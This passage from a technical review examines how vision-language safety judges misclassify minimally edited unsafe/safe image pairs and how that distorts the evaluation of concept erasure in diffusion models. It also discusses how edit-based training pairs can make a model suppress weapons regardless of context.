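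Helbling and colleagues tested how well vision-language models detect small changes that make an unsafe image safe. They gave each model a written safety policy and asked it to judge, one image at a time, whether images from SafetyPairs were safe. SafetyPairs is their set of unsafe images and minimally edited safe versions. No model exceeded 76% accuracy, and guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o scored 63.1% and identified only 39.2% of the unsafe images. On ordinary images from the dataset that supplied the originals, it scored 68.1% and identified 46.2% of the unsafe ones.

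The models' most common error was calling both images in a pair safe. A stricter threshold would catch more of the unsafe images, but Helbling and colleagues found that the pairs were generally harder than ordinary images at any threshold. Part of the problem is how these models process images. The image encoder in LLaVA 1.5, one of the models tested, gave the two images in a SafetyPairs pair very similar representations, and the model was more likely to misjudge a pair when the representations were more similar. That encoder comes from CLIP, which Q16 and the CLIP score also use, so several of the field's standard measures may share the weakness.

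Errors of this size could seriously distort a test of unlearning. GPT-4o flagged 39% of the unsafe images, and its precision of 75% implies that it also flagged about 13% of the safe ones. At those rates, a generator that produced only unsafe images would have a defence success rate of 61%. If an eraser cut the true share of unsafe images from 80% to 20%, the flagged share would fall only from 34% to 18%, which would understate the improvement.

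These percentages do not apply directly to DUO's tests. SafetyPairs consists of deliberately difficult images, while attack prompts often produce blatant ones. DUO's question is also broader than a written policy. Helbling and colleagues published their results in October 2025, and newer models may do better. Patel and colleagues describe their automatic measures as imperfect and potentially biased, and suggest adding human studies.

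Researchers could use the noise-prediction error to test for fine features without a judge. They would calculate how much unlearning raised the error on each image in labelled pairs held out from training. After a selective edit, the error should rise for the unsafe image and stay almost the same for its safe partner. If it rises by similar amounts for both, the model has lost something the two images share.

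### Gestures, symbols and context

Nudity, faces and dog breeds are things a picture contains, but some harms depend on how its parts relate or on one small detail. Liu and colleagues give the example of a knife, which is harmless in a kitchen but not in a scene of harassment. Their main experiments do not test whether AlignGuard's finished model can still draw a cook with a knife. DUO's pairs for guns raise the same question, since only the unsafe image is meant to contain a gun. Every such pair favors the image without a gun, so training could also suppress guns in a museum or a hunting scene.

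Pairs could in principle teach the distinction between violent and harmless uses of a knife, provided that the knife appears in both images. One image might show a man threatening someone with a knife, and the other the same man in the same kitchen, slicing bread with it. The images would then differ mainly in the man's posture and the presence of a frightened victim. However, creating such a pair requires a larger edit than removing the knife, and editing pipelines usually aim for the smallest change that makes an image safe. A pipeline that keeps replacing weapons with harmless objects produces closely matched pairs, but they teach the model to treat the weapon as unsafe regardless of context.

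An insulting gesture or a hateful symbol presents the opposite difficulty, because the important difference between the two images may be tiny. Diffusion-DPO averages the error over every position, so if a gesture covers 1% of the image, a difference confined to it counts no more than a difference a hundredth as large spread over the whole image. A slight change in lighting could therefore outweigh the gesture. SDEdit will often introduce such changes because it redraws the entire scene. Instruction-based editing should introduce fewer, and Xu and colleagues' method of giving more weight to the positions where two images differ could strengthen the signal from the remaining differences.
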